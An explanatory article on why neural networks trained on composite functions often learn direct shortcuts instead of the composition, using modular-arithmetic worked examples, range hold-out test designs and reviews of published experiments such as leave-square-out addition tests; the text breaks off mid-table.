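# Why neural networks memorise composed functions instead of learning the composition, and how restricted input ranges expose the failure

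## What it means to learn a composite function without learning its parts

A composite function applies one function to the output of another. If f maps an input x to f(x), and g maps f(x) to g(f(x)), then the composite function h maps x to g(f(x)). The functions f and g are the components of h, and f(x) is the intermediate value.

Many everyday questions have this form. Someone who wants the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* can first find the author, John Boyne, and then look up his birth year, 1971. The title is x and the author is the intermediate value. An arithmetic example is adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, so that 922 becomes 1022 and then 2044. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tests large language models on both tasks, among others.

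A person can get both answers without finding the intermediate value. Adding 100 and then doubling is the same as doubling and then adding 200, so they can go from 922 to 2044 without computing 1022. No formula gives the year from a book's title, but someone who has memorised a list of titles and years can answer 1971 without knowing who wrote the book.

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, from a few hundred to many billions of them. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on example inputs, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. When every example is a pair (x, g(f(x))), the error depends only on the final output. A network that outputs 2044 for 922 therefore has no error on that example, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the intermediate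 value, 1022.

### What a network can learn from the pairs

Under pointwise memorisation, the network stores each training example separately. It returns 2044 for 922 because that pair was in the training data, but it cannot give a useful output for 923 if 923 was absent.

A direct solution maps x to g(f(x)) without computing f(x). It may still generalise, giving correct answers for unseen inputs that resemble the training inputs. Pointwise memorisation is the extreme case, in which the solution doesn't generalise at all.

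A compositional solution computes f(x) and then applies g to it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, produced what look like all three on a single task. Each input contained a number from 20 to 100 followed by two letters, and some irrelevant numbers as filler. The letters stood for operations: a adds 5, b adds 1, c subtracts 2 and d subtracts 8. For the number 23 followed by a and b, the intermediate value is 28 and the answer is 29. Four letters make sixteen ordered pairs. The researchers trained networks on fourteen of them and held out c-d and d-c. They then tested each network on new sequences with the trained pairs and on sequences with the held-out pairs. Depending on the training settings, some networks did badly on both tests, some did well on both, and a large group did well on the trained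 pairs but badly on the held-out ones.

The three kinds of network differ in how much they have to store. The compositional solution needs the four operations. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, an earlier paper by the same group (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), describes the in-between networks as learning ten mappings, one for each pair of operations when order is ignored. Pointwise memorisation needs a separate entry for every training example. There are over 1,100 combinations of a number with a trained pair, and the filler numbers multiply that total.

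A network described as having memorised a composite function has usually learned a direct solution. It has learned what a-b does as one unit and uses that unit correctly in sequences it has not seen, but it has not learned that a adds 5. The word "memorised" can cause confusion because it suggests a lookup table, which would fail on any new example.

### Why a random test does not settle the matter

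To find out whether a network generalises, researchers keep some examples out of training and test the network on them. They usually use a random split, setting aside, say, a fifth of the examples at random. These test inputs are in-distribution, because they come from the same source in the same way as the training inputs. Out-of-distribution inputs differ from the training inputs in some respect, which should be specified. A combination hold-out tests a network on components that each occurred in training but never together. For example, Zhang and colleagues test their networks on the number 50 followed by c and d, when 50, c and d each appeared many times in training but c and d were never paired. The other main kind is a range hold-out, which leaves a connected region of inputs, such as every number between 40 and 60, out of training and uses it as the test.

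Pointwise memorisation fails on a random split, but a direct solution and a compositional one can both score close to 100%, so the split can't distinguish them. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* when they fine-tuned language models on simple arithmetic. Accuracy was 100% under a random split but dropped sharply when they held out a block of neighbouring sums, even though more than 95% of the examples remained for training.

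A test of composition can also be easier than it looks. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known method that trains a network on many small invented languages, each with its own hidden rules, and tests it on new languages. The network answered 95.2% of 2,000 new queries correctly. But 178 of the 200 test languages used a set of rule forms that had already occurred together in training, so most queries tested new symbols in familiar patterns. The same network could answer both parts of a two-rule chain correctly and still get the chain wrong. Willkomm and colleagues rank this kind of benchmark accuracy as the weakest of three levels of evidence for composition, below tests that deliberately change the structure of the problem and recovery of the rules from the network's internal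 computations.

### Clock arithmetic and transformers

Many of the experiments use modular arithmetic, which works like counting hours on a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 7 + 8 = 3 modulo 12, where 3 is the remainder when 15 is divided by 12. Any whole number can replace 12. Hu and colleagues used 113, so their numbers ran from 0 to 112.

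Modular arithmetic is useful to experimenters because the set of inputs is finite and small enough to test in full. The answers also stay within the same set of numbers, so a network never has to produce a number larger than any it saw in training. Modular arithmetic makes the direct solution especially easy to see. Moving a clock's hand forward 5 hours and then 9 hours leaves it where a single move of 2 hours would, so the composite of two shifts is another shift, no more complicated than either part.

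Neural networks compute in layers, each of which works on the numbers that earlier layers produced. Most large language models, and most of the small networks in this field, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, digits or single symbols, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In a typical layer, attention carries information from one token position to another, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

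Each layer computes a result from the current list of numbers and adds it to those numbers instead of overwriting them, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, people speak of a residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that information can therefore persist across many layers. In a transformer, a compositional solution means that the residual stream comes to contain a representation of f(x) at some layer, and a later layer computes g from it. The representation of f(x) must appear before the last layer, so that a layer is left to apply g.

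### Other names for the same distinction

Researchers have given these solutions many inconsistent names, mainly because some names describe what a network does and others describe what happens inside it. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) trace much of the field's disagreement to this difference in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. They draw a parallel with animal psychology, where experimenters took success at matching pairs of objects as a sign that an animal understood "same" and "different". Others later showed that some animals were getting the right answers by responding to how varied the set of objects was.

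Zhang and colleagues call their two main outcomes memory-based and reasoning-based. They sorted networks first by accuracy, then examined their internal states. Inputs with the same intermediate value produced similar internal states in networks that answered the missing pairs correctly, but mostly did not in the in-between networks. The internal states of the reasoning-based networks are therefore consistent with their behaviour. "Memory-based" is a looser label because it covers both pointwise memorisation and direct solutions that generalise.

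*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) uses the terms "memorization" and "reasoning" for a similar task but defines them by accuracy alone. A memorisation solution fits the training data but fails on unseen pairs of operations. The training set contained every possible number with every trained pair, so no in-distribution examples were left for testing. "Memorization" in that paper could therefore mean either a lookup table or a direct solution that would have generalised to held-out numbers.

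Hu and colleagues distinguish case-based from rule-based reasoning by how sensitive a network is to its training data. If removing similar examples from the training set ruins the answer, the network was relying on cases. This criterion does not test whether a network has learned the parts of a composite function. A network that had learned "double and add 200" as a formula would count as rule-based, since it needs no nearby examples, yet it never computes x + 100. Hu and colleagues also note that following rules takes some memory. To add 42 and 57 digit by digit, one must know that 2 + 7 is 9. They still count this as rule-based because the list of such facts is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it.

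Khandelwal and Pavlick classify a model's processing solely by its internals. They call it compositional if f(x) appears in the residual stream on the way to the answer, and direct or idiomatic if it does not, and they found both kinds in the language models they examined. Their terms come closest to the definitions above, with two reservations. Failing to detect f(x) does not prove that it is absent. And although they expect the compositional mechanism to generalise better and describe the idiomatic one as "memorization", they say they did not test the connection.

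"Pattern matching" is harder to classify. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, use it to mean generalisation by substitution. If two fragments of input always lead to the same result in the training data, the network can treat them as interchangeable. Networks that did this well grouped together the fragments that share an intermediate value, so they represented something like f(x), even though substitution sounds like a direct solution. They still failed on inputs that no such substitution could reach.

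The term "direct models" can also mislead. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) uses it for models trained only on final outputs. The term describes the training data, so a direct model could in principle arrive at any of the three solutions.

| Names in the literature | Source | What decides the label | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
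| Memory-based / reasoning-based | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Accuracy on trained and missing pairs, with internal checks | Any direct solution, including pointwise memorisation / compositional solution |
| Memorization / reasoning | Ali | Accuracy on unseen pairs | The same, without internal checks |
| Case-based / rule-based | Hu and colleagues | Whether accuracy survives the removal of similar examples | A direct solution tied to nearby examples / a compositional solution, or a direct one that has found a general formula |
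| Idiomatic or direct / compositional | Khandelwal and Pavlick | Whether f(x) is detectable inside the network | Direct solution / compositional solution |
| Pattern matching | Chang and colleagues | Whether substituting interchangeable fragments leads to the answer | No single match |
| Direct model / step-by-step model | Pruthi and colleagues | Whether the training data include intermediate outputs | None: the terms describe training |

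### What the difference predicts

The solutions give the same answers on familiar inputs, so which one a network has learned may matter only when someone wants to predict an answer that nobody has checked. In their 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues designed a test on which two kinds of network would give different answers. They used the same four operations but deliberately trained the networks on one false result, that subtracting 2 and then 8 takes away 6 in total. They left the reverse order, 8 and then 2, out of training. When given 50 and the reverse order, a network that composes the two operations should answer 40. A network that treats the pair as a unit, and assumes that order makes no difference, should answer 44. Both kinds appeared, depending on how the researchers had set the starting weights, and both could be accurate on the pairs they had trained on.

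Networks can fail as badly on inputs outside the trained range as on a new pairing. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) reports that when networks were trained to return the number they received, their error rose steeply above and below the range of training numbers. Willkomm and colleagues trained on inputs of at most eight tokens, and accuracy on new queries fell from 64.5% at eight tokens to 16.3% at nine.

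Failures of this sort need careful interpretation, because they also occur when a network learns to return a number unchanged, a function with no components to miss. A network that has learned the composition can also fail outside the training range. Suppose it has learned to add 100 and then double, from inputs up to 999. Its doubling step has never handled a value above 1,099, so it may well give the wrong answer for an input of 5,000 even if the first step correctly produces 5,100.

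## A worked example with two shifts on a restricted range

Two functions on the digits 0 to 9 show how a limited range of inputs can leave the composition undetermined. The function f adds 3 and takes the remainder modulo 10, and g adds 4 and takes the remainder modulo 7.

f(x) = (x + 3) mod 10

g(z) = (z + 4) mod 7

A sum that reaches the modulus wraps, starting again from 0. For an input of 2, f gives 5, and g turns 5 into 9, which wraps to 2. For an input of 8, f gives 11, which wraps to 1, and g turns 1 into 5.

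Suppose a network trains only on composite examples with inputs from 0 to 6, and 7, 8 and 9 form the range hold-out. The table compares the right answers with the outputs of two simple rules that never compute f(x). One copies the input and the other takes its remainder modulo 7. The numbers illustrate the problem and come from arithmetic, not from a trained network.

| Input x | In training? | f(x) | Right answer g(f(x)) | Copy x | x mod 7 |
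|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Yes | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Yes | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Yes | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | No | 0 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | No | 1 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | No | 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 |

For inputs up to 6, x + 3 is at most 9, so f adds 3 without wrapping. Then g adds 4 to get x + 7 and takes the remainder modulo 7, which is x again. Copying the input and taking its remainder modulo 7 are both direct solutions with no training error, but they get every held-out input wrong.

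A network that copies its input in training may not copy a 7, just as the networks in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* failed to copy numbers outside their trained range. No training answer is above 6, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) argues that networks tend to respond to unfamiliar inputs with outputs from their training data. The right answers, 4, 5 and 6, all occur in training, so a lack of practice with those outputs can't explain a failure.

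### What the training examples leave open

With shifts, it is possible to work out exactly what information is missing. Suppose that f adds a and wraps at m, while g adds b and wraps at n. If k is the number of times f wraps for a given input, then f(x) = x + a − km, and

h(x) = (x + a + b − km) mod n.

When f never wraps on the training range, k is always 0, so m drops out of the formula and the two shifts appear only as the sum a + b. The examples therefore contain no information about where f wraps or how the total shift is split between f and g.

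Even someone who knew that f was a shift modulo 10 and g a shift modulo 7 could not work out the two shifts from inputs 0 to 6. Four pairs of shifts fit those examples perfectly but give different outputs for the remaining inputs.

| f adds | g adds | Answers for 7, 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 0, 1, 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 0, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4, 5, 6 |

A network could therefore learn to apply two steps in turn but still learn the wrong steps. If f and g could be any functions, all 343 combinations of three answers from 0 to 6 would be possible.

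A training range hides f's modulus if f wraps for none of its inputs or for all of them, because k is constant in both cases. For example, a network trained only on 7, 8 and 9 would be given the answers 4, 5 and 6, which fit "subtract 3". To reveal the modulus, the training range has to include inputs on both sides of the point where f wraps.

Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026) ran into this rule in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, where they tested a way of encoding numbers for modular addition with several moduli and input ranges. They excluded two settings as "degenerate". The moduli in these settings were 231 and 385, but the inputs were below 100, so no sum could exceed 198 and ordinary addition would always have been right.

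Before judging a network on missing answers, we can check whether the data determine them. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers to predict how a row of binary cells changes from step to step under a fixed rule. The training signal skipped every cell whose surroundings matched certain patterns, so the networks were never shown the right output for those patterns. But a wrong output there would cause errors one step later at cells that were included in the training signal. Using an equation solver, Gray found that one step of data never determined the missing outputs and that two steps always did. For one of the rules, networks trained on single steps reached 63% accuracy on the missing patterns, about as good as always giving the most common answer. Networks trained through four steps averaged 97%. The single-step failure is therefore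 not evidence that transformers can't learn the rule, because one step of data did not determine the missing outputs.

### When the two moduli are equal

The worked example depends on f and g having different moduli. If g also wraps at 10, the two shifts combine into one, and the composite is (x + 7) mod 10 for every input from 0 to 9. A network that learns this single shift has found a direct solution that is correct on every input, so no test based only on the composite's inputs and outputs can distinguish it from a compositional solution, whichever inputs the experimenter holds out.

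The same problem arises whenever m is a multiple of n, not only when the two moduli are equal. Each time f wraps, it subtracts m, which leaves the remainder modulo n unchanged, so the term km in the formula has no effect. This happens, for example, if f wraps at 10 and g wraps at 5. If g wraps at 7 instead, each wrap of f changes the final answer by 3 modulo 7.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with two shifts of different moduli and a restricted range. The nearest is in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo p, where the longer number had four digits, and tested them on numbers of up to nine digits. According to the paper's analysis, the networks learned to cut each number down to its last four digits, which is the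 same as taking its remainder modulo 10,000, and then add modulo p. No training number reached 10,000, so the cut never changed a training answer. This is the reverse of the worked example, because the network's solution has a wrap that the true function lacks, but in both cases the training range excludes the inputs on which the wrap would change the answer.

The results depended on whether 10,000 was a multiple of p. For p = 101, accuracy was 100% on four-digit numbers, zero on five-digit numbers and about 1% beyond that. For p = 100, it stayed at 100% up to nine digits. The networks may have been ignoring the extra digits in both cases, but those digits never affect the answer modulo 100. For p = 150, ignoring them leaves the answer unchanged about a third of the time, and accuracy on the longer numbers was about 33%.

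In a related experiment, *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sequences made by adding two repeating sequences and taking the remainder. The models learned the combinations of periods they were trained on but did poorly on withheld combinations and on periods outside the trained range.

Xu and colleagues' experiment shows what a network does when more than one function fits its training range. It has a weakness as a test of composition, because the training data contained no non-zero digits in the fifth place. Even a network that had learned to add first and then take the remainder would have had no information about what such a digit meant.

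### Three conditions for a fair range test

The original version of the two-shift test has the same weakness. A compositional network trained only on composite examples from 0 to 6 can fail on 7, 8 and 9 for three reasons, and a fair test has to rule out each of them.

The training data must contain the symbols 7, 8 and 9 as inputs. In many small transformers, each number is a single token with its own list of learned values, which start out random. If 7 never appears as an input, the network can't learn from training what its list should contain or that 7 comes after 6. *Anchor Function* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls it "impractical" to divide training and test data by number range. One of its alternatives is to train each operation on its own set of numbers, so that every number appears in training, and then test each number with a different operation.

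The training data must also show what f does to 7, 8 and 9. Learning to use these symbols in another operation wouldn't teach a network that f maps 7 to 0, and the composite examples are also consistent with f mapping 7, 8 and 9 to 10, 11 and 12.

The last condition is that the training data show what g does to 0, 1 and 2, the intermediate values that 7, 8 and 9 produce. The composite examples never include these values, because inputs from 0 to 6 give intermediate values from 3 to 9. On those values g always wraps exactly once, so it is the same as subtracting 3. A network could therefore get every training example right by computing f correctly and then subtracting 3 in a second step. Given a 7, it would correctly compute 0, but there is no symbol for −3, so its answer could be anything. An experimenter who saw only the wrong answer might conclude that the network had memorised the composite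 function, although it had computed f(x) and passed it to the second step.

Suppose again that f and g could be any functions. If training covers f on all ten digits but g only through the composite examples, all 343 combinations of answers remain possible. The same is true if training covers g completely but leaves out f on 7, 8 and 9. If it covers both completely, only the combination 4, 5, 6 remains. Someone who knew that g was a shift modulo 7 would need fewer examples, but a network starts without that information. Li's general theorem has a similar requirement, that every input a component receives in the test must have occurred somewhere in training.

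### A design that meets the conditions

The solution is to train one network on three tasks, with a marker in each input to show which task it is. The network learns f and g separately, each on its full range, and only the composite examples are restricted.

The shifts in the worked example are a poor choice for this design. Once g is a task in its own right, a network can skip f and apply g directly to 7, 8 and 9, which gives the right answers, 4, 5 and 6. A network that applies only f gives 0, 1 and 2, the same as taking the remainder modulo 7. Both coincidences arise because f begins to wrap at 7, which is also g's modulus. As a result, f lowers 7, 8 and 9 by exactly 7, which does not change g's output.

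Different shifts avoid this, and larger numbers provide more test inputs:

f(x) = (x + 20) mod 100

g(z) = (z + 50) mod 70

The network trains on f and g separately for every number from 0 to 99, and on the composite for inputs from 0 to 69. The composite returns x on those inputs, so copying the input fits the training examples. The test uses inputs from 80 to 99, where f wraps. Their intermediate values are 0 to 19, which never occur in the composite examples but are covered by the separate training on g. Inputs from 70 to 79 are left out of both the composite training set and the test set. Since f doesn't wrap there, the right answer is the same as the remainder of x modulo 70. These inputs can still help show whether a network that fails the main test has learned to copy x or to take the remainder.

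Two more checks would make a failure easier to interpret. The experimenter should train a second network of the same design on the composite for all 100 inputs, to test whether a network of that size can fit the function at all. The experimenter should also repeat the main run from many random starting weights, because results can vary widely. Gray found that, with one rule, only 8 of 80 shorter runs recovered the missing output.

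Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) used a similar design in *Assign and Add*. Each input assigned numbers to some letters and ended with a sum modulo 59, such as b + 19 where b was 17. The network had to look up the letter and then add. Training also included sums of two plain numbers, alongside sums with one or two letters, so the network could learn addition without the look-up. The researchers left about 30% of the number pairs out of all three kinds of sum, and kept certain letters out of the first or second place. The network was 99.4% accurate on the missing pairs and 99.6% accurate on letters in new places.

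The missing pairs made the test harder than the three conditions require, because the network had never seen those sums even as plain numbers. But Exoo and colleagues withheld number pairs and letter positions, so their result does not show how the network would handle a missing range. They also found that the network handled the composite examples, two-letter sums, reliably only when training had at least about one of them for every five plain sums. In the two-shift design, a failure with very few composite examples might only show that the network had not learned what the composite marker meant.

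### What the errors would indicate

The first check is that the network gets f right on 80 to 99 and g right on 0 to 19, because otherwise a wrong answer on the composite shows nothing about composition. If the network passes, its wrong answers on the composite can help identify the shortcut it used, since the likely shortcuts give different results for every test input.

| Answer for 80 | Answer for 95 | What the network appears to do |
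|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65 | Applies f and then g |
| 80 | 95 | Copies the input |
| 10 | 25 | Takes the remainder modulo 70, or applies f without wrapping and then g |
| 0 | 15 | Applies only f |
| 60 | 5 | Applies only g |
| No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern | Has no rule that extends to these inputs, or can't use the result of f as an input to g |

Consistently right answers would be strong evidence for a compositional solution, since nothing in the composite examples favours 50 over 10 as the answer for 80. Answers of 10 and 25 are ambiguous. They could come from a direct solution that takes the remainder modulo 70, or from a network that composes the two steps but makes an error in the first, adding 20 to 80 and passing 100 to g without wrapping. An experimenter would have to look inside the network to tell which.

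If the network applies only f or only g to 80, it may be responding to the symbol 80 and ignoring the marker. In training, 80 appears with f alone and with g alone, but never with the composite.

Answers with no consistent pattern are the hardest to interpret, because a network that gives them may still have learned both functions. Khandelwal and Pavlick confirmed that large language models can often compute f(x) and g(z) separately and still fail to compute g(f(x)).

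In a small experiment by Li, each input was three binary digits. The first step compared the first two digits and gave 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. The second step compared that result with the third digit in the same way. Li trained on six of the eight possible inputs and held out 100 and 110. The training examples included every pair of digits that each step needed for the held-out inputs, although the network never practised the steps separately. An ordinary network fitted all six training examples but got both held-out inputs wrong in all 25 runs.

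Since there are only two possible outputs, those errors mean that the ordinary network answered 0 for 100 and 1 for 110, the second digit each time. In the training examples that ended in 0, the first digit was always 0 and the right answer was always the second digit. Copying the second digit would therefore fit those examples and produce the same errors on the held-out inputs. Li also tested a network with the two steps built into its structure, using a training method that removed surplus information from the intermediate value. This network answered both held-out inputs correctly in every run.

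## Experiments that remove a range of inputs from training

The best-known range hold-out is the leave-square-out test of Hu and colleagues, which uses pairs of numbers instead of single inputs. Each pair is a point on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. The researchers removed a square from the grid, trained a model on the remaining pairs and tested it on the pairs inside the square.

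They did this for five tasks. Three were kinds of addition: ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 99, addition modulo 113, and addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 8 + 1 gives 10. The fourth was to compute a + 2b + 3 from a and b. The fifth was a word problem that gave the numbers of heads and legs on a farm and asked how many rabbits and chickens there were.

The main model was GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it separately for each task, continuing its training on new examples. In ordinary addition, the square contained every pair of numbers from 40 to 60, or 441 of the 10,000 pairs. With a random split that put 70% of the pairs in training, GPT-2 scored 100% on every task. With the square removed instead, it had more training data, but inside the square it answered correctly only near the edges. Hu and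 colleagues call the region of errors a hole.

Unfamiliar numbers can't explain why GPT-2 failed on the missing pairs, because 50 still appeared in training with 79 different partners. If each number contributes a fixed amount to the sum, the training pairs also determine the missing answers. For example, 50 + 50 must equal (50 + 10) + (10 + 50) − (10 + 10), which is 100. GPT-2 had not learned a contribution for each number that stayed the same across partners.

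A random split is much easier, partly because it leaves the mirror images of many held-out sums in training. To answer 23 + 40, a model that has seen 40 + 23 may only need to learn that order doesn't matter. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) finds that in addition modulo 61, with a third of all pairs in training, between 798 and 827 of the 2,494 held-out pairs had their mirror image in the training set. In Hu and colleagues' random split, about 70% of held-out pairs would. No sum in their main held-out square has its mirror image in training, because the square lies on the diagonal of the grid and contains both versions of each sum.

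The hole appeared wherever the researchers put the square. It remained when they extended the numbers to 499 and enlarged the square in proportion. It also remained when they rebalanced the training set so that the numbers in the square were no longer rarer than the rest. But when they shrank the sides of the square from 20 to 10, GPT-2 got every held-out sum right. One possible reason is that every point in a small square is close to a training pair. Another is that the small square leaves some sums of two numbers in the 40s, such as 41 + 42, in the training set, whereas the larger one removes them all.

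### Missing neighbours or missing digits

The second explanation fits another version of the experiment, in which GPT-2 learned to write out each addition column by column before giving the answer. With the same square removed from training, the hole shrank to two triangles. One of them contains 47 + 48, where the tens column needs 4 + 4 + 1. That step never occurs in training, because the units column never receives a carry and no training pair has a 4 in both tens places. The model got 42 + 43 right, where the tens column needs only 4 + 4, a common step in the units column.

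Hu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, on base-9 addition from random starting weights. It correctly answered 788 for 400 + 388, but gave 500 for 400 + 400 (the right answer is 800) and 501 for 400 + 401. The researchers suggest that the model relied on how close 388 and 400 are, since they differ by only 1 in base 9.

Another possible explanation is that training left out one digit sum. The square contained every pair in which both numbers began with 4, so the model never added 4 and 4 in the leading place during training. Its answer of 501 is wrong only in that place. The sum 400 + 388 was also in the square, but training included other sums with a leading 4 and a leading 3. These errors are at least as consistent with a model that adds roughly digit by digit and hasn't learned one digit sum as with a model that borrows from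 neighbouring sums.

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026; OOD means out-of-distribution) uses digit rules to choose what to hold out. Each rule maps two digits and an incoming carry to an output digit and an outgoing carry. A simple method that only collected these rules from the training examples got every answer right when two-digit sums were split at random, but failed when the held-out sums were chosen by their units digits or their carries. Failure can also have causes other than missing rules. Small language models trained on two-digit addition failed on three-digit sums, although the full set of two-digit sums contains every rule.

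### Larger models and longer training

The table gives some of Hu and colleagues' results for other models and training methods. The number ranges are in ordinary base-10 notation.

| Model | Task and range | Side of square | Accuracy, random split | Result inside the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Addition, 0 to 99 | 20 | 100% | Hole |
| GPT-2, trained from scratch | Base-9 addition, 0 to 99 | 20 | Over 98% | Hole |
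| Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch | Base-9 addition, 0 to 99 | 20 | 92% | 30.2% correct |
| Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch | Base-9 addition, 0 to 699 | 140 | 100% | Hole |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | Base-9 addition, 0 to 699 | 300 | 99.98% | 97.5% correct, with a small hole |
| One-layer transformer | Addition modulo 59 | 16 | 100% | Holes in all five runs |

The exceptions are large models that had already trained on a great deal of text. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the published version of Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition, they found no clear hole, and the errors lay along diagonals of the grid, both inside and outside the square. But the model had not learned a method that works for numbers of any length, since its accuracy fell from 92% on four-digit sums to 51% on six-digit sums. When the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B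 + I = BA, the model still fitted its training data, but a hole appeared. Its earlier success therefore depended on how the numbers were written, perhaps because its earlier training data included similar arithmetic.

GPT-3.5 got 97.5% of the sums right in a held-out square that covered almost a fifth of the grid. Hu and colleagues treat the remaining errors as evidence of case-based reasoning because they cluster in one area. This evidence is weak, since the model got most sums right even far from any training pair. All of these models are several generations old, and GPT-3.5 already did far better than GPT-2, so the large holes in GPT-2's accuracy are a poor guide to what current models would do.

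The experiment in the last row of the table tests whether small transformers learn a general method for modular addition. Some transformers trained on this task start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, which is called grokking. Researchers found that such networks represent numbers as angles and add the angles, much like moving the hand of a clock. This method should work for every pair of numbers. Hu and colleagues copied the settings of one such study, including its 20,000 passes through the data, and changed only which pairs they held out. Accuracy on the missing square rose after the networks had fitted the training data, but it stayed well below training accuracy.

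A shortage of examples doesn't explain this result. The square contained only 8% of the pairs, and each possible answer still had at least 42 of its 59 pairs in training. Hu and colleagues report only accuracy for these runs, so it isn't clear whether the networks failed to learn the angle method or learned a version that worked only near the training pairs.

### Settings that shrink the hole

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger version of the addition test in 2025, with numbers from 0 to 999. They removed the pairs in which both numbers were between 400 and 600, about 4% of the total. They varied the size of the random starting weights and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training.

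The networks were generally accurate inside the missing square when they had small starting weights or strong weight decay, but not when they had large starting weights or weak decay. The pattern held for GPT-2, for a much smaller two-layer transformer, and for GPT-2 fine-tuned from its published weights. Training a transformer on addition therefore does not always produce a hole.

Strong weight decay isn't always enough, though. Hu and colleagues' one-layer networks had holes even with a high weight decay coefficient of 2.0. The two studies used different tasks, networks and starting weights, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered.

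The structure of the network can also help. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) changed a transformer's attention so that some of its inputs pass through sine and cosine functions, which repeat at regular intervals. They repeated the leave-square-out test on modular addition and on a linear formula, and reported that their design reduced the holes. Repeating functions suit modular addition because its answers also repeat, but those of a linear formula don't, so this match can't explain the improvement on both tasks.

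### What networks compute beyond their training range

Inputs above the largest training number or below the smallest pose a different problem from a hole, which has training examples on every side. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem about how one common type of network behaves on inputs outside the training range.

The theorem concerns feed-forward networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit returns its input if the input is positive and returns zero otherwise. A network of such units computes a function made of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. It has a finite number of units, so its output must eventually follow a straight line, but that could happen very far from the training data. The theorem shows how quickly the output straightens. If F is the trained network, v is a direction away from the origin and t is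 the distance travelled, then for any further step h,

[F((t + h)v) − F(tv)] / h → β as t grows,

where β is a fixed slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within any small error ε of β once t is of the order of 1/ε.

The proof assumes a two-layer network of unlimited width, trained in extremely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths, Xu and colleagues found that the outputs became almost linear soon after the inputs left the training range. The networks failed to continue curves such as squares, cosines and square roots. They continued linear functions well, but only when the training inputs extended in every direction from the origin. Errors on linear functions were much larger when the training data kept one input constant or limited some inputs to one sign.

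This helps explain the copying shortcut in the two-shift example. If a ReLU network received the training inputs as quantities rather than separate symbols, it would probably continue the straight line from 0 to 6 and return values near 7, 8 and 9 for the held-out inputs. The correct answers drop suddenly between 6 and 7, but there is no evidence of that drop in the training data.

Changing the type of unit can change how a network extrapolates beyond its training range. Xu and colleagues found that networks with cosine units could extrapolate a cosine. Two-layer networks whose units squared their inputs could extrapolate a quadratic function, but four-layer versions could not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Good extrapolation therefore required a network that matched the function, and the designer has to know that match or find it by trial.

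The theorem does not apply directly to GPT-2, which receives numbers as tokens with learned lists of values, and it does not describe what happens inside a hole. Other architectures may follow a different rule beyond their training range, as *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) found with machines based on a form of spatial memory. The paper trained them to add binary numbers using inputs of limited length, then tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Machines trained on lengths up to 10 gave the right sums at those lengths but scored 72% to 83% on the longer inputs. The paper calls what they learned a "quus", the philosopher Saul Kripke's word for a rule that agrees with addition on every sum a person has met but differs from it on others. When training included lengths up to 20, scores on the long inputs rose to between 97% and 99%.

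### Single networks and networks built in modules

The leave-square-out test removes only certain pairs of numbers from training, and each number still appears in other pairs. Two studies of regression, where the outputs are continuous, show that a network can handle such missing combinations if its designers divide it into suitable parts.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, trained networks to draw pictures of two simple shapes from a list of their positions, sizes, colours and types. One network, which they call monolithic, processed the whole list together. The other, with about the same number of weights, had a separate module for each shape and a fixed rule for laying one drawing over the other. In the main experiment, one shape at a time varied freely in training while the other kept to fixed settings, so the networks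 saw every version of each shape but few of the combinations.

The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000. Lower numbers are better.

| Training data | Network | Error on inputs like those in training | Error on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
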